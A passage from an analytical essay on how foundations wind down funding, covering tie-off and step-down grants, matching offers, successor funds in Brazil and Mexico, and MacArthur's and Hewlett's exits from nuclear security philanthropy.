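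Independent surveys later found that far fewer people in Malawi and Uganda were using the dispensers than Evidence Action had believed, and GiveWell decided not to renew its funding there either. Evidence Action's *Following the evidence, even when it's hard* announced a 24-month transition that would end the dispensers in Malawi and cut them back in Uganda. Evidence Action planned to wind down the least cost-effective areas first and to give ministries time to include the dispensers in their annual budgets. In Kenya, several county health departments had already committed to maintaining some of the dispensers.

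### A worked example

In an illustrative case, a foundation tells a grantee that it will stop paying $100,000 a month. The grantee finds no new money for six months. After that, new income rises evenly until it replaces the full $100,000 in month 24.

If the foundation stops paying on the day of the notice, the grantee falls $600,000 short over the first six months. Over the next 18 months, the monthly shortfall drops steadily from $100,000 to nothing, averaging $50,000. That adds $900,000, for a total gap of $1.5 million.

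Three months of full funding after the notice would cost $300,000 and leave a gap of $1.2 million. Twelve months would cost $1.2 million and leave a gap of $400,000, as the grantee would by then be replacing a third of the lost income. The grantee would also have raised $100,000 between months six and twelve, while the foundation was still paying in full. If it could save that money, the gap would be only $300,000.

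A step-down grant could pay the full amount for six months and then shrink as the new income grows. It would cost $1.5 million, exactly enough to close the gap. Level funding for 24 months would cost $2.4 million, $900,000 more than the grantee needs.

The months in this example run from the date of notice, whichever grant pays for them. If the foundation gives notice when its current grant has a year left, it has already promised the first $1.2 million, and a tie-off grant of $300,000 to $400,000 covers the rest. If it waits until the current grant runs out, the same protection costs another $1.5 million. Early notice would thus save the foundation more than $1 million, as long as the grantee uses the time to look for money.

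The results depend heavily on how fast new money comes in. In the table's fast case, the grantee raises nothing for three months and replaces all the lost funding by month 12. In the slow case, it raises nothing for a year and doesn't replace all the lost funding until month 36. The gaps are calculated on the assumption that the grantee spends early income instead of saving it.

| Funding after the notice | Cost | Gap left, fast case | Gap left, main case | Gap left, slow case |
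|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $750,000 | $1.5 million | $2.4 million |
| Full for 3 months | $300,000 | $450,000 | $1.2 million | $2.1 million |
| Full for 12 months | $1.2 million | $0 | $400,000 | $1.2 million |
| Step-down over 24 months | $1.5 million | $0 | $0 | $900,000 |
| Full for 24 months | $2.4 million | $0 | $0 | $300,000 |

The step-down fits the main case perfectly only because its schedule assumes the right fundraising speed. If new money arrives more slowly, the foundation's payments shrink before the grantee can replace them, and if it arrives faster, the foundation pays twice what was needed. The foundation could avoid this by adjusting each payment to the actual shortfall, but then every dollar the grantee raised would reduce its final grant by a dollar, giving it little reason to hurry. A fixed schedule that lets the grantee keep any surplus avoids that problem.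 The foundation can reserve some extra money for grantees whose fundraising is slow despite real effort.

No final grant of ordinary size can make up for new funding that never arrives. In that case, twelve months of full funding costs $1.2 million and delays the loss of funding by a year, but the loss is just as large. If new income levels off at $50,000 a month, the grantee has a permanent shortfall of $600,000 a year. It then needs to shrink to half its size, and the best use of the final grant is to pay for that change early.

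### Whether the money would do more elsewhere

The main argument against tie-off grants is that they pay for work the funder now ranks below its other options. By September 2025, for example, GiveWell wanted new grants to do about ten times as much good per dollar as giving cash to poor people, and it had estimated the 2022 dispenser grant at about five times. If a funder spends $1.5 million on final funding for work of that quality, it does about as much good as $750,000 would do at the threshold. The other $750,000 is the cost of leaving gradually, and the people it would have helped have no part in the discussions between the funder and the grantee.

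Final grants also take up staff time. Bridgespan says that winding down one set of grantees while building up another is like running two grantmaking operations at once. It describes a foundation that moved its programme staff to new areas too early, so calls and emails from the old grantees went unanswered.

Another objection is that a tie-off grant may only delay the loss of funding. GiveWell estimated a 20 percent chance that Unlimit Health would raise enough outside money to continue properly in both countries after March 2026, but made the grant anyway. The two extra years still had some value, since children would get treatment during that time and the governments would have advance warning. One funder in Kibbe's study, speaking about supporting organizations with no other donors, admitted to "a long, poor track record of staying in there when we shouldn't have".

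One argument for a final grant is that it protects what the funder has already paid for. Past spending is not in itself a reason to spend more, but the argument works when a small further sum secures a result that would otherwise be lost. Between 2016 and 2022, GiveWell recommended about $13 million for a programme that supplied a children's pneumonia drug in Tanzania. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2026) puts the final exit grant at about $1 million. One aim throughout was for the government to take over buying the drug. Results for Development, which ran the programme, reports that the government did so fully.

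Final grants can also prevent waste. A sudden closure scatters trained staff and may leave equipment unmaintained, and restarting later costs more than keeping a smaller programme running. The funder may also be wrong to leave. In early 2023, GiveWell decided to stop paying for malaria medicine in Chad because it judged the programme not cost-effective enough, but it provided an extra year of exit funding. Malaria Consortium's *Grant request* (2025) says that the Global Fund then took on 20 of the districts from 2025, while 10 others found no other funder. GiveWell had meanwhile revised its analysis, and its *Malaria Consortium — SMC Expansion in Chad (June 2025)* (2025) reports that it renewed funding on a smaller scale in 2024. The exit year had kept the programme running long enough for GiveWell to renew its funding and for the Global Fund to take on districts.

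GiveWell also lists reputation among its reasons for exit grants, and Bridgespan describes a donor whom a newspaper accused of "abandoning the homeless" after it failed to help its grantees find other money. Reputation is a poor reason to spend charitable funds if only the donor benefits, but it can also affect what grantees are willing to attempt. The expanded dispenser programme would have made up about a third of Evidence Action's income, and losing GiveWell's support could have destabilized the organization. By promising exit funding, GiveWell took on part of that risk. A grantee that expects its funder to leave abruptly has good reason to stay small or refuse such work. An exit grant can encourage such work only if it is promised in advance, because by the time of the exit the grantee has already taken the risk.

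The case for a tie-off grant is strongest when the grantee depends heavily on the funder and a successor is likely to appear within the grant period. It is also strong when the funder encouraged the grantee to grow. The objections are stronger when the grantee has many other funders, or when the funder has good evidence that the work is failing. If nobody else is likely to pay, giving the grantee time to find another funder is a weak reason to fund two years of normal operations. The grantee's staff and the people it serves may still need several months' notice and a funded closure. A funder that can't tell whether a successor will appear could pay for the first year in full and agree with the grantee on a date to decide whether to continue or close, early enough that the remaining money covers either.

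## Helping grantees find other money

Many departing funders help their grantees look for other money, but they rarely have time to help all of them equally. One member of the funders' group described by Bissell and colleagues surveyed the finances of the grantees it was leaving, identified those most at risk of financial distress, and told other funders about them. Staff should ask the grantee before passing on such a warning, because a foundation that hears an organization may soon run out of money could easily decide not to fund it.

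### Why a dominant funder is hard to replace

When one foundation pays for most of the work on a problem, other donors tend to assume the work is covered. A funder who had played a central role in a field told Kibbe that this role had made it harder to attract others, who saw the foundation as already so involved. Giving elsewhere makes sense while the foundation stays, since $100,000 will usually do more good where money is short. But when the foundation leaves, few other funders have staff who know the organizations, and the grantees have little practice approaching other funders.

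The departing funder can correct the impression by publishing what it paid for, when each part of the funding ends and how much money is still needed, but prevention works better. Many of the funders Kibbe interviewed said that if they could start again, they would share leadership with others, for instance through a steering committee. A foundation could also refuse to pay more than half of any established grantee's budget. The grantee would then have to find other donors while the foundation could still vouch for it, though some grantees would stay smaller.

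Other funders may also take the exit as a judgment on the whole field. Bissell and colleagues report that programme staff at some foundations feared one funder's exit would lead decision-makers elsewhere to question the same kind of work. The departing foundation's executives can tell their counterparts at other foundations why it is leaving and share evaluations of the work. If they are leaving because they think the work has failed, they can't honestly give other funders much reassurance, but they can still say which grantees did well.

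Some funding gaps are too big for the remaining funders to fill. A grantee that loses $1 million a year would need twenty new funders giving $50,000 each to replace it, all with their own application forms, reports and renewal dates. The departing funder could look for one or two large donors itself, or ask several small ones to accept the same proposal and report.

The work may also not suit other funders. One grant maker told Kibbe that grantees who "stretch" to qualify for funding may be unable or unwilling to keep up the effort once the funder has gone. Their programme was designed around the departing funder's strategy, so they may need part of their final grant to redesign it for others.

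### Introductions

The cheapest form of help is a personal introduction. A programme officer calls a counterpart at another foundation, describes the grantee's work, explains why their own foundation is leaving and arranges a meeting. Arabella Advisors, an American consultancy for donors, also suggests asking other donors whether they could give in future, which can save the grantee a hopeless application. It recommends paying for evaluations too, which the grantee can show to donors outside its usual circle.

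A program officer's introduction to another foundation only helps if the work fits that foundation's strategy. The officer also has to make the awkward case that the work deserves money their own employer will no longer provide. Offering to share the cost of the first year makes this more convincing. Officers will think first of the grantees they know best, who may already have good contacts, so they should start from a list of the grantees most at risk.

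Kibbe's interviewees advised making introductions early, because funding partnerships are very hard to form at the end. Bissell and colleagues also find it easier to interest other funders in a portfolio that is opening than in one that is closing, although they think a late effort can still succeed.

Sceptics in Petrovich's study of field exits called the search for replacement donors "musical chairs". If a second foundation drops another organization in the same field to take on the grantee, the grantee is saved at that organization's expense. The usual reply is that funders should recruit partners at the start. Early partners get to know the work, and each pays a smaller share of the cost, so one departure does less damage.

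That reply doesn't fully meet the objection, because the early partners' money may also have been diverted from similar work. This matters to a funder concerned for the whole field, though not to a grantee trying to pay salaries. For such a funder, an introduction to a donor who has never given to the field is worth more than one to a donor who already gives, even though the new donor is less likely to say yes.

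### Matching grants

In a matching grant, the departing funder promises to add to what the grantee raises from others. The ratio sets how much the funder adds per dollar raised, the cap is the most it will pay, and the deadline is the last day a gift counts.

Suppose a foundation offers two dollars for every dollar the grantee raises by 31 December, up to $200,000. A grantee that raises $60,000 receives a $120,000 match and has $180,000 in all. If it raises $100,000, it reaches the cap and has $300,000. If it raises $150,000, the match stays at $200,000 and the total is $350,000. If it raises $60,000 by the deadline and $40,000 in January, it has $220,000, which is $80,000 less than if all the gifts had arrived in time.

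The offer gives the grantee a good argument to make to new donors, since each dollar they give brings in three, up to the cap. But this is only true if the foundation would otherwise keep its money. If it would have paid the $200,000 anyway, it has misled the donors about what their gifts achieve. And if it does hold the money back, the grantees who are worst at fundraising get the least help. A foundation can reduce this problem by paying part of the final grant unconditionally and matching only the rest. That also keeps a failed campaign from closing the organization.

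A deadline gives donors a reason to act, but a foundation whose board meets twice a year may not be able to decide within three months. Short deadlines therefore favour individual donors. Some of them may give in December what they would have given in March, leaving the grantee short of money the following spring. To avoid this, the funder can match only gifts from new donors and increases from existing ones, and count signed pledges before the money arrives. Open Philanthropy has also offered a two-to-one match.

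### Pooled funds

Several donors can pay into a pooled fund, whose staff or committee decides on the grants. If five donors each provide a fifth of the money and one leaves, the fund loses 20 percent, and the others can keep every grantee going on somewhat smaller grants. Grantees write one application instead of five. A donor new to the field can rely on staff who already know it.

The donors have to agree on what the fund is for, give up some control over individual grants and pay for the staff. A pool offers little protection if the departing funder supplied most of the money, because its exit abruptly cuts funding for the fund and everyone it supports. Pooling also concentrates power, since an organization that the committee turns down may lose all five donors at once.

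The Trust-Based Philanthropy Project's *Ending Well*, a set of questions for funders about closing relationships with care, includes a looser option called relay funding, in which one foundation takes over from another. This avoids a joint committee, but the grantee has to trust that the next foundation will still want to fund the work when its turn comes, possibly under a new president.

### Training and convening

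Departing funders often pay for fundraising training, but the limited evidence suggests it works poorly when it comes late. One funder in Kibbe's study had to leave a field at very short notice and gave its grantees, most of which it had created, fundraising consultants. The funder didn't think any of the grantees had worked successfully with their consultant, and the consultants mostly told it that the grantees weren't willing to do what was needed. Another funder also reported poor results from this kind of support and had done better by bringing in new donors directly.

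These are two funders' recollections, and consultants whose advice failed have a reason to blame the client. But there is a plausible explanation. An organization created by a foundation may never have had to ask anyone else for money. In a few weeks, a consultant can teach it to write a proposal, but other donors need much longer to get to know it. The foundation's staff already know those donors and can usually get them to return a call.

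In Kibbe's cases, the most effective efforts to strengthen grantees began long before the exit and continued throughout the funding. The Beldon Fund, an American environmental foundation, told grantees from its first day that it would close after ten years. It spent heavily on a fundraising programme, with expert training, for grantees in the states it considered most important. Grantees who start that early can practise asking real donors for money while the old grant still pays their salaries.

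Grantees should choose this help themselves, partly because, as one funder told Kibbe, whatever a funder says has undue weight. An organization that hopes for one more grant will find it hard to refuse a course that the funder suggests. One funder described by Bissell and colleagues first asked its grantees what help they wanted. They most often wanted help with their finances, so the funder and the Ford Foundation's Mexico office set up a ten-month programme in which local coaches worked on each organization's main concerns. A programme director in the same funders' group said that grantees did not need another workshop but wanted something tailored to the changes they had to make.

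Bringing grantees together can help them plan for the exit, share what they know about other funders and present their work as a group. Meetings cost little, but someone has to organize them after the funder leaves. In one of Kibbe's cases, the grantees had relied on the foundation's staff and energy to meet. The foundation offered them a consultant to help organize meetings, but they still had to lower their expectations of what they could do together. The funder said this seemed obvious in hindsight.

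Meetings also become harder when grantees need the same money. Grantees who had lost a major funder warned others that colleagues may suddenly become competitors, and one feared that organizations would drift into other work. A joint proposal to a new donor gives grantees a reason to keep cooperating, as long as they agree beforehand how to divide a grant. The departing funder can pay one grantee to employ a coordinator for a year or two after the funder leaves.

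### Reserves and endowments

A funder can also leave behind a reserve or an endowment, which reduces the need for new donors. If a grantee is about to lose $100,000 a month, a $1 million reserve would cover the loss for ten months. An endowment of the same size paying 5 percent would provide $50,000 a year, only half a month's loss, but should continue indefinitely.

A reserve is more useful than an endowment to an organization that expects new income but doesn't know when it will arrive. An endowment makes sense for a modest permanent cost that donors dislike paying, such as keeping an archive open. The Trust-Based Philanthropy Project includes "mini endowments" among its options. Either one can put off new donors, who may see a large bank balance and conclude that the organization doesn't need their money. A written rule about when the grantee may spend the money makes the balance easier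 to explain. An endowment also needs competent investment management, and it keeps supporting the organization even if the work stops being useful.

### New funding bodies in Brazil and Mexico

The most ambitious form of transition support is creating a new funding body that carries on after the original funder leaves. When the W.K. Kellogg Foundation left Brazil in 2011, it created Fundo Baobá, which makes grants for racial equity. Kellogg built Baobá's endowment by matching donations. *Fundo Baobá ganha reforço de US$ 5 milhões* (Cotias, 2022) reports that Kellogg promised three reais for every real Baobá raised in Brazil and two dollars for every dollar from abroad, up to $25 million. The higher match for money raised in Brazil gave Baobá a reason to look for Brazilian donors, who were less likely to leave the country as Kellogg had.

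Progress was slow at first. Fundo Baobá (2017) reported in a presentation that by July 2017 it had raised $2.7 million and supported 64 projects with a total of R$3.8 million. At two-to-one, it would have needed $12.5 million from other donors to collect the whole match.

The largest matched gift followed the 2018 murder of Marielle Franco, a Black city councillor in Rio de Janeiro. The Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and the Brazilian foundation Ibirapitanga gave jointly in her memory, and Kellogg's match raised the total to $10 million, according to the Open Society Foundations' *International and Brazilian Partners Announce a Fund for Marielle Franco*. Cotias puts Kellogg's part at $7 million, so the other donors gave about $3 million, roughly as much as Baobá had raised in its first six years. By June 2022 Kellogg had paid about $12 million, more than half of it to match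 this gift. Baobá's director, Giovanni Harvey, told Cotias that the fund would not build its endowment on assassinations.

None of the published descriptions of the match mentions a deadline, and Kellogg still had about $13 million left to pay eleven years after Baobá's founding. If Kellogg had stopped matching in mid-2017, it would have paid at most about $5 million, and the gift in Franco's memory would not have been matched. The drawback was that Baobá had little investment income in its early years.

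Baobá has since attracted donors with no connection to the original exit, including the American philanthropist MacKenzie Scott, who gave $5 million. Its endowment has grown to about R$120 million, less than half of the R$250 million it hoped in 2022 to have by 2026. At 5 percent, R$120 million would provide R$6 million a year. Baobá was still making grants in October 2026, when it was taking applications from Black women's organizations for ten grants of R$300,000 each, paid over 20 months (Crobelatti, 2026, *Programa Marielle Franco abre edital para apoiar mulheres negras*).

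The MacArthur Foundation ended its grantmaking in Mexico in 2020, after awarding more than $230 million there since 1984. Its last contribution was $10 million over five years for a new successor fund called Acento, Acción Local. Paula Castells Carrión writes in *ACENTO* that a study MacArthur commissioned while preparing to leave found that philanthropic money was concentrated on large, well-established organizations in Mexico City. MacArthur therefore designed Acento for small human rights and social justice groups, mostly outside the capital.

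MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, announced that Acento had chosen 17 groups in 12 states from the more than 400 that answered its first call for proposals in 2020. Acento later expanded to 69 groups in 25 of Mexico's 32 states and promised most of them at least three years of funding. Castells Carrión reports that half its funding goes to organizations with less than $13,000 a year or no earlier funding. An established organization in Mexico City that had lost a large MacArthur grant could expect little from Acento. Acento continued to fund the cause, but MacArthur's former grantees had to rely on their final grants and whatever other donors they could find.

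Acento was also expensive to run at first. It spent 55 percent of its money on operations in 2022 and 30 percent in 2023. Some of this may have paid for the advice it gives grantees, and any new fund needs staff before it can make many grants. Still, a funder choosing between setting up a new body and making larger final grants should count these costs.

Other donors have kept Acento going beyond its first five years, though on a smaller scale. The Ford Foundation gave it about $1.1 million for the four years to October 2025, and a second Ford grant of just under $1.1 million, or $355,000 a year, runs from June 2025 to May 2028. The Open Society Foundations and the Wellspring Philanthropic Fund have paid for work on Indigenous and Afro-Mexican rights. MacArthur's founding grant came to $2 million a year if Acento spent it evenly over five years, but the MacArthur Foundation's *Acento, Acción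 Local* page lists the grant as running for seven years, so the money may have lasted longer. Either way, Acento has to find several more donors of Ford's size or make fewer grants.

Sharon Bissell, who ran MacArthur's Mexico office, had become co-chair of Acento by June 2023 (Sola 2023). An appointment like this keeps the old funder's knowledge and contacts in use. It also means that Bissell and colleagues' favourable mention of Acento comes partly from someone close to the project.

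A new body can thus depend on a single donor at first, just as the grantees did. Kellogg's match made Baobá look for other donors from the start, whereas Acento could begin making grants almost immediately but had to diversify its funding later. A funder can combine the two approaches by giving a fixed sum for the first few years and a long match for the endowment. Open Philanthropy also spun out its criminal justice programme as a new body, Just Impact, and the Long-Term Future Fund has a successor too.

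A departing funder may be able to use an existing fund instead of creating a new one. In 2001, MacArthur handed a leadership programme in Mexico to Fondo Semillas, an existing feminist fund. MacArthur had supported 91 people through the programme, and Semillas supported another 88 before the programme ended in 2013, according to the MacArthur Foundation. An existing fund already has staff, a board and some donors of its own. A new fund is easier to justify when the departing funder wants to reach groups that existing funds overlook, as in Mexico in 2020.

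## Leaving a whole field

A foundation can arrange introductions and matching offers much more easily for one grantee than for fifty. When it leaves a whole field, organizations with similar missions lose a funder at the same time, and most of them turn to the same few donors.

Suppose a foundation pays thirty groups $300,000 a year each, and the field's other donors could together find another $3 million a year. If the foundation drops one group, those donors can easily replace its grant. If it drops all thirty, the groups lose $9 million a year, and the donors can either fully fund ten of them or give all thirty a third of what they lost. A group with a better proposal may save itself, but probably at another's expense, which is the "musical chairs" problem on a larger scale.

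The damage can also spread between organizations, because groups in a small field hire each other's former fellows, publish together and split the cost of conferences. A group that never took the departing funder's money may still lose the partner it needed for its main project.

The foundation's staff leave along with its money. They may be the only people who have read every grantee's reports and know which groups are planning the same study and which are nearly out of cash. Grantees who compete for money have little reason to share this with each other. Cao Yu and colleagues write that programme officers in place-based work can become indispensable to grantees, so removing them suddenly would be an immense loss. First 5 Los Angeles, one of the funders they interviewed, prepared for this by having its officers help grantees form partnerships and then withdraw from the daily work. The Annie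 E. Casey Foundation kept in touch with its former sites through joint learning and documentation after its initiative ended.

### Which fields can withstand an exit

Petrovich's study of field exits offers several scales for judging whether a field can sustain itself. They cover how established the field is, how many funders and organizations it has, and how aware the public is of it. A field can be strong on one scale and weak on another.

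Each scale matters when a large funder leaves. In an established field, some other foundations already know the work. If there are many funders, one exit removes a smaller share of the field's income, and if there are many organizations, one can take over the staff or projects of another that closes. Public awareness helps groups raise money from individuals, who can decide faster than a foundation's board. The number of funders probably matters most in the first years after an exit, because it largely determines how much income disappears at once.

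The scales also suggest some good signs to look for a few years later: other funders have arrived or increased their giving, new people still find jobs in the field, and someone has taken over the job of bringing organizations together. Not every grantee has to survive, because a field may have more organizations than it needs. It matters more that the essential work continues, perhaps under another name.

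Grantees called most field exits devastating, while one veteran funder had "never seen a field collapse". Both accounts can be true, because a field that loses a third of its income may still hold conferences and publish papers, and so look much the same to a funder, even though the exit was devastating for the people who lost their jobs. Avoiding collapse is also a very low standard, since a field can lose most of its younger staff and a decade of progress without collapsing.

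### Hewlett's seven years in nuclear security

Nuclear security has had several large exits, and consultants evaluated two of them in detail. The field also resembles AI safety in some respects, because much of the work is research and policy advice on a catastrophic risk, and a few foundations have long funded a large share of it.

The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a large American funder, entered the field with an exploratory grant in 2007. It expanded this into an initiative that cost $24.7 million over seven years, or about $3.5 million a year, and ended in 2015. The initiative was a special project outside Hewlett's main programmes. Its leaders thought quick policy gains were possible, and it set more than 100 specific targets, some concerning NATO and others international treaties.

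The initiative was meant to be temporary, but people forgot that. Gienapp, Reisman and colleagues (2017), in *The Legacy of a Philanthropic Exit*, explain that Hewlett often renews or extends such projects for several years. Partnerships formed and expectations grew with each extension. Hewlett's staff, the grantees and the other funders were all unsure when the initiative would end, and many were disappointed when the exit plan took shape. Two of the four authors worked for Hewlett, so their criticism is more credible than their praise would have been.

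An embedded exit can thus turn into an organic one without anyone deciding it should. Every extension gives grantees a reason to expect another. A foundation that extends a temporary initiative can prevent this by stating a new end date each time and the conditions under which it would stay longer.

### MacArthur's withdrawal from nuclear security

The MacArthur Foundation's exit was much larger. According to its *Nuclear Challenges* page, the foundation had provided $460 million for nuclear security over three decades before starting a new strategy in 2015. Under this strategy, one of four time-limited "Big Bets", it provided another $100 million by 2020.

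MacArthur's share of the field's money is harder to estimate because the total varied a great deal from year to year. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) used data from the Peace and Security Funders Group, a network of foundations where Toma had worked. MacArthur gave an average of about $15 million a year from 2014 to 2020, and private philanthropy as a whole gave about $47 million a year, so MacArthur supplied roughly a third. A 2022 forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, lists totals of $83.7 million for 2018 and only $33.5 million for 2020. MacArthur's average annual giving would have been 18 percent of the first total and 45 percent of the second.

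The share also varied between grantees. Toma found that MacArthur supported some of the largest organizations in the field and a number that had few other major funders. An average for the whole field is a poor guide to how hard the loss would be for the second group.

#### The decision and the announcement

The strategy's goal was for countries to stop producing the uranium and plutonium needed for nuclear weapons and to eliminate their stockpiles. MacArthur hoped for a stronger system of treaties and norms by 2025 and an international agreement by 2030. To track progress, it hired ORS Impact, the consultancy that had also evaluated Hewlett's initiative.

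The results were mixed. *Nuclear Challenges* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) credits grantees with practical policy proposals and with contributing to government decisions, such as the closure of a plutonium facility in South Carolina. Grantees had also kept talks between countries going while several treaties were collapsing. But the evaluators found no evidence that the system was becoming stable enough to meet the long-term goals. They attributed this partly to the limits of what private organizations can achieve when governments are unwilling to act.

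The MacArthur Foundation drew up a plan for about $30 million in final grants before deciding at the end of 2020 to leave the nuclear field, according to its *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*. It told grantees by email in February 2021 and published the evaluation that month. Over the following weeks and months, staff answered grantees' questions in video calls, according to Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*. The foundation made its last grant decisions in June 2022, ended its nuclear grantmaking in 2023 and closed the programme in 2024.

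MacArthur mostly followed the advice in the exit literature. Grantees heard within about two months of the decision, had nearly three years before the grantmaking ended, and got a reason they could repeat to other donors. Rachel Bronson, who then headed the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thanked MacArthur for giving grantees three years to prepare. Telling grantees by email was the weak point, since the usual advice is to give such news personally, at least to those who depend most on the money.

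The exit still came as a surprise. John Tierney, a former congressman who directs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, told Inside Philanthropy that he doubted anyone in the field had expected it. A Big Bet was supposed to end, but MacArthur had funded nuclear work under various names since the 1980s, and it closed this programme earlier than planned. Like Hewlett's staff, MacArthur's later concluded that a foundation should have a concrete exit plan from the start and avoid ambiguous messages.

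Grantees also disputed the reason for leaving. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association pointed out that experts had been working to end production of weapons material since the 1960s, and thought it could be unrealistic to expect a breakthrough in five or ten years. Tierney said the field should get credit for slower progress, such as the fall in the number of nuclear weapons from over 70,000 to under 15,000 since the Reagan administration. This is a fair criticism of the targets but a weaker one of the decision to leave, because a foundation may reasonably prefer problems where its money gets results faster, and governments signed the agreements Tierney had in mind for many reasons besides the grantees' work.

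The published evaluation showed other donors that MacArthur was leaving because of the strategy's prospects and that it still thought well of much of the grantees' work. But it also gave sceptical donors a good argument for staying away, since $100 million had not brought the long-term goals any nearer. If MacArthur had given no reason, though, donors would have guessed at one.

#### The final grants

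For the field as a whole, MacArthur's nuclear funding ended in steps, falling from about $15 million a year to about $10 million during the final grants, and then to nothing. Individual grantees had very different experiences, because the foundation used part of the money for new work. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) divides nearly $26 million of that money into four parts.

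| Part | Purpose | Total | Grantees | Average per grantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve | Flexible support for the field's main organizations | $12.8 million | 10 | $1.28 million |
| Cultivate | Bringing in new people and organizations | $5.5 million | 13 | $420,000 |
| Innovate | Research that questions deterrence theory | $4.3 million | 5 | $860,000 |
| Lead | Security risks from the growth of nuclear power | $3.1 million | 5 | $620,000 |

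The ten organizations in the first row got half of this money. They included the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute. The four parts together had 33 grantees, compared with the 88 organizations that had received nuclear grants between October 2014 and June 2020. Some of the others shared $2.6 million in separate final grants, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *$21 Million to Support a Stronger More Diverse Nuclear Field*.

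Concentrating the money made sense if the aim was to keep a few essential institutions alive. It did less for small groups with no other large funder, which Toma considered the most endangered. MacArthur could have protected more of them by not funding the new work, which cost about as much as supporting the main organizations.

The case for the new work was that the field had had the same leaders for decades and needed new ideas and people. But drawing people into a field just before its largest funder leaves is risky for them. A few grantees told the evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave it, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. The evaluators also noted that two years gave scholars little time to produce a substantial body of rigorous work on deterrence. A final programme of this kind is more likely to succeed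 if another funder has agreed to continue it, or if it pays for something that can be finished before the funding ends.

Some grantees tried to make the benefits of their grants last after the money ran out. *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, an account of the first year by MacArthur staff members Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, mentions an organization that used its multiyear grant to win matching funds from an individual donor. Another proposed putting its last grant into an endowment for a permanent fellowship in nuclear policy.

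#### What happened to the grantees

ORS Impact followed the exit through 62 interviews between December 2022 and July 2024, about half of them with grantees and the rest with other funders and experts. All ten of the main organizations had taken steps to raise money, and nearly half had found some replacement funding, though this could be a small part of what they had lost. Most of the ten, including some with new funding, doubted they could go on working as before. A couple thought their organization or the whole field was in crisis, a couple were confident, and most were anxious but hopeful.

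The evaluators nevertheless rated this part of the programme as having made "good progress", the highest score they gave. The rating makes more sense given that the goal was to offer these organizations flexible support. MacArthur did so, and the grantees found it invaluable. They had much less success replacing the money, even though these ten had received the largest grants and were probably the best known to other donors.

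Public statements by grantees are a poor guide to how badly losing a funder hurt them. In the summer of 2021, Tierney wrote to the center's supporters "with considerable urgency" about what losing one of its larger funders would mean. He later told Inside Philanthropy that the organization was very stable and would adjust. Fundraising may have gone well in the meantime, but a director also has reason to sound worried when asking for donations and calm when giving an interview that other funders will read. Tierney was also keeping communication with MacArthur open in case it changed its mind.

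In 2022, Toma had predicted with "very high confidence" a massive and perhaps irreversible brain drain. The interviews fit a milder outcome, in which some newcomers left but the established organizations were still working in mid-2024. But nobody appears to have counted the people who left the field, and interviews with surviving grantees would miss many of them.

#### Who filled the gap

Besides making grants, MacArthur's staff had taken a leading role in the field, held meetings of grantees and helped them improve their communications. Ploughshares, a smaller funder in San Francisco, tried to take over some of this work by convening organizations and supporting them with services and flexible grants. Its head, Emma Belcher, had led MacArthur's nuclear programme for nearly a decade, so at least one remaining funder had someone who knew the grantees well. The remaining funders could also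 compare plans in a working group.

New money came mainly from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and expected to give about $10 million a year. Including Longview's money, Toma forecast a shortfall of about $5 million a year after 2023, assuming that everyone else kept giving as before. But other donors had probably begun to cut back before MacArthur left. The database used for the forecasting question shows total nuclear funding falling by two-thirds between 2018 and 2021, to $27.2 million, while MacArthur was still giving. The most recent figures may have been incomplete, however, and a few large multiyear grants can distort a single year's total.

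Ploughshares was still operating in November 2026, when it used its 45th anniversary to ask for year-end gifts in *Forty-five years of building a safer world* (2026). A funder that has to raise its own money each year can coordinate a field, but it can't easily replace a foundation that gave $15 million a year from its endowment.

### Exits from fields with more funders

MacArthur left criminal justice reform soon afterwards, which allows a rough comparison. Between 2014 and 2018 it had provided 25 percent of American foundations' money for that field, not far below its average share in nuclear security. It used similar methods, giving grantees tie-off grants and training and telling other donors about the coming gaps. The John Howard Association, which monitors prisons in Illinois, said MacArthur had been clear since 2022 that the association's current grant would be the last.

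Inside Philanthropy reported that the talks with other donors had already produced new support in criminal justice and in climate, another field MacArthur was leaving. MacArthur introduced one climate grantee, the Alliance for Tribal Clean Energy, to a joint fund that gave it $1.5 million for a year. Nuclear grantees had the most severe difficulties, partly because they had few other funders to approach. Criminal justice had several large funders, including Arnold Ventures and the Ford and Kellogg foundations.

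This supports Petrovich's emphasis on the number of funders, and suggests that a careful process can't make up for having too few. But it is one journalist's account, based on a few grantees while the other two exits were under way. The head of the John Howard Association also expected the loss to be felt, despite any new money in the field.

The Skillman Foundation in Detroit concentrated on dividing its final money fairly when it left one of its areas of work. It first analysed how the exit would affect grantees of different sizes and kinds, then gave them all a three-year step-down, with more money for those it expected to be hit hardest, such as small grassroots groups. Laila Bell of Skillman told Grantmakers In Health that the foundation also gave each grantee a separate sum for its own needs, such as fundraising or planning. Nonprofits often spend everything they have on the people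 they serve, and the separate sum made them feel free to spend on themselves. Skillman has commissioned an outside evaluation of whether it kept to the principles it announced.

Jaime Vazquez described a similarly well-regarded exit by his former employer, the Omidyar Network, which gave grantees early warning and generous final funding. One grantee told Vazquez the exit was in the top quarter of those it had experienced, though few people would tell a foundation's interviewer that the foundation had treated them badly. Vazquez said that even a good exit does harm, because grantees lose the funding.

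MacArthur's nuclear grantees disagreed with its reasons for leaving the field, but they could explain those reasons to other donors. The NoVo Foundation gave a muddled explanation of its 2020 cuts, so its grantees had nothing as clear to tell them.

### Why nobody knows what an exit costs a field

In all of these cases, people can describe what happened after the funder left but not what would have happened if it had stayed. The effect of MacArthur's exit from nuclear security is also hard to isolate because Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, in the middle of the exit. The invasion made nuclear risk more urgent, which may have attracted donors, but it also made diplomacy harder, which may have discouraged them.

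The size of the loss depends on an assumption about other funders. Toma reaches a gap of $5 million a year by subtracting Longview's expected $10 million from MacArthur's $15 million. That is right if Longview came in because MacArthur was leaving. If Longview would have come in anyway, the field would have had money from both, so MacArthur's exit cost it the full $15 million a year. The true figure could also be in between, and even Longview's staff might not know what it is.

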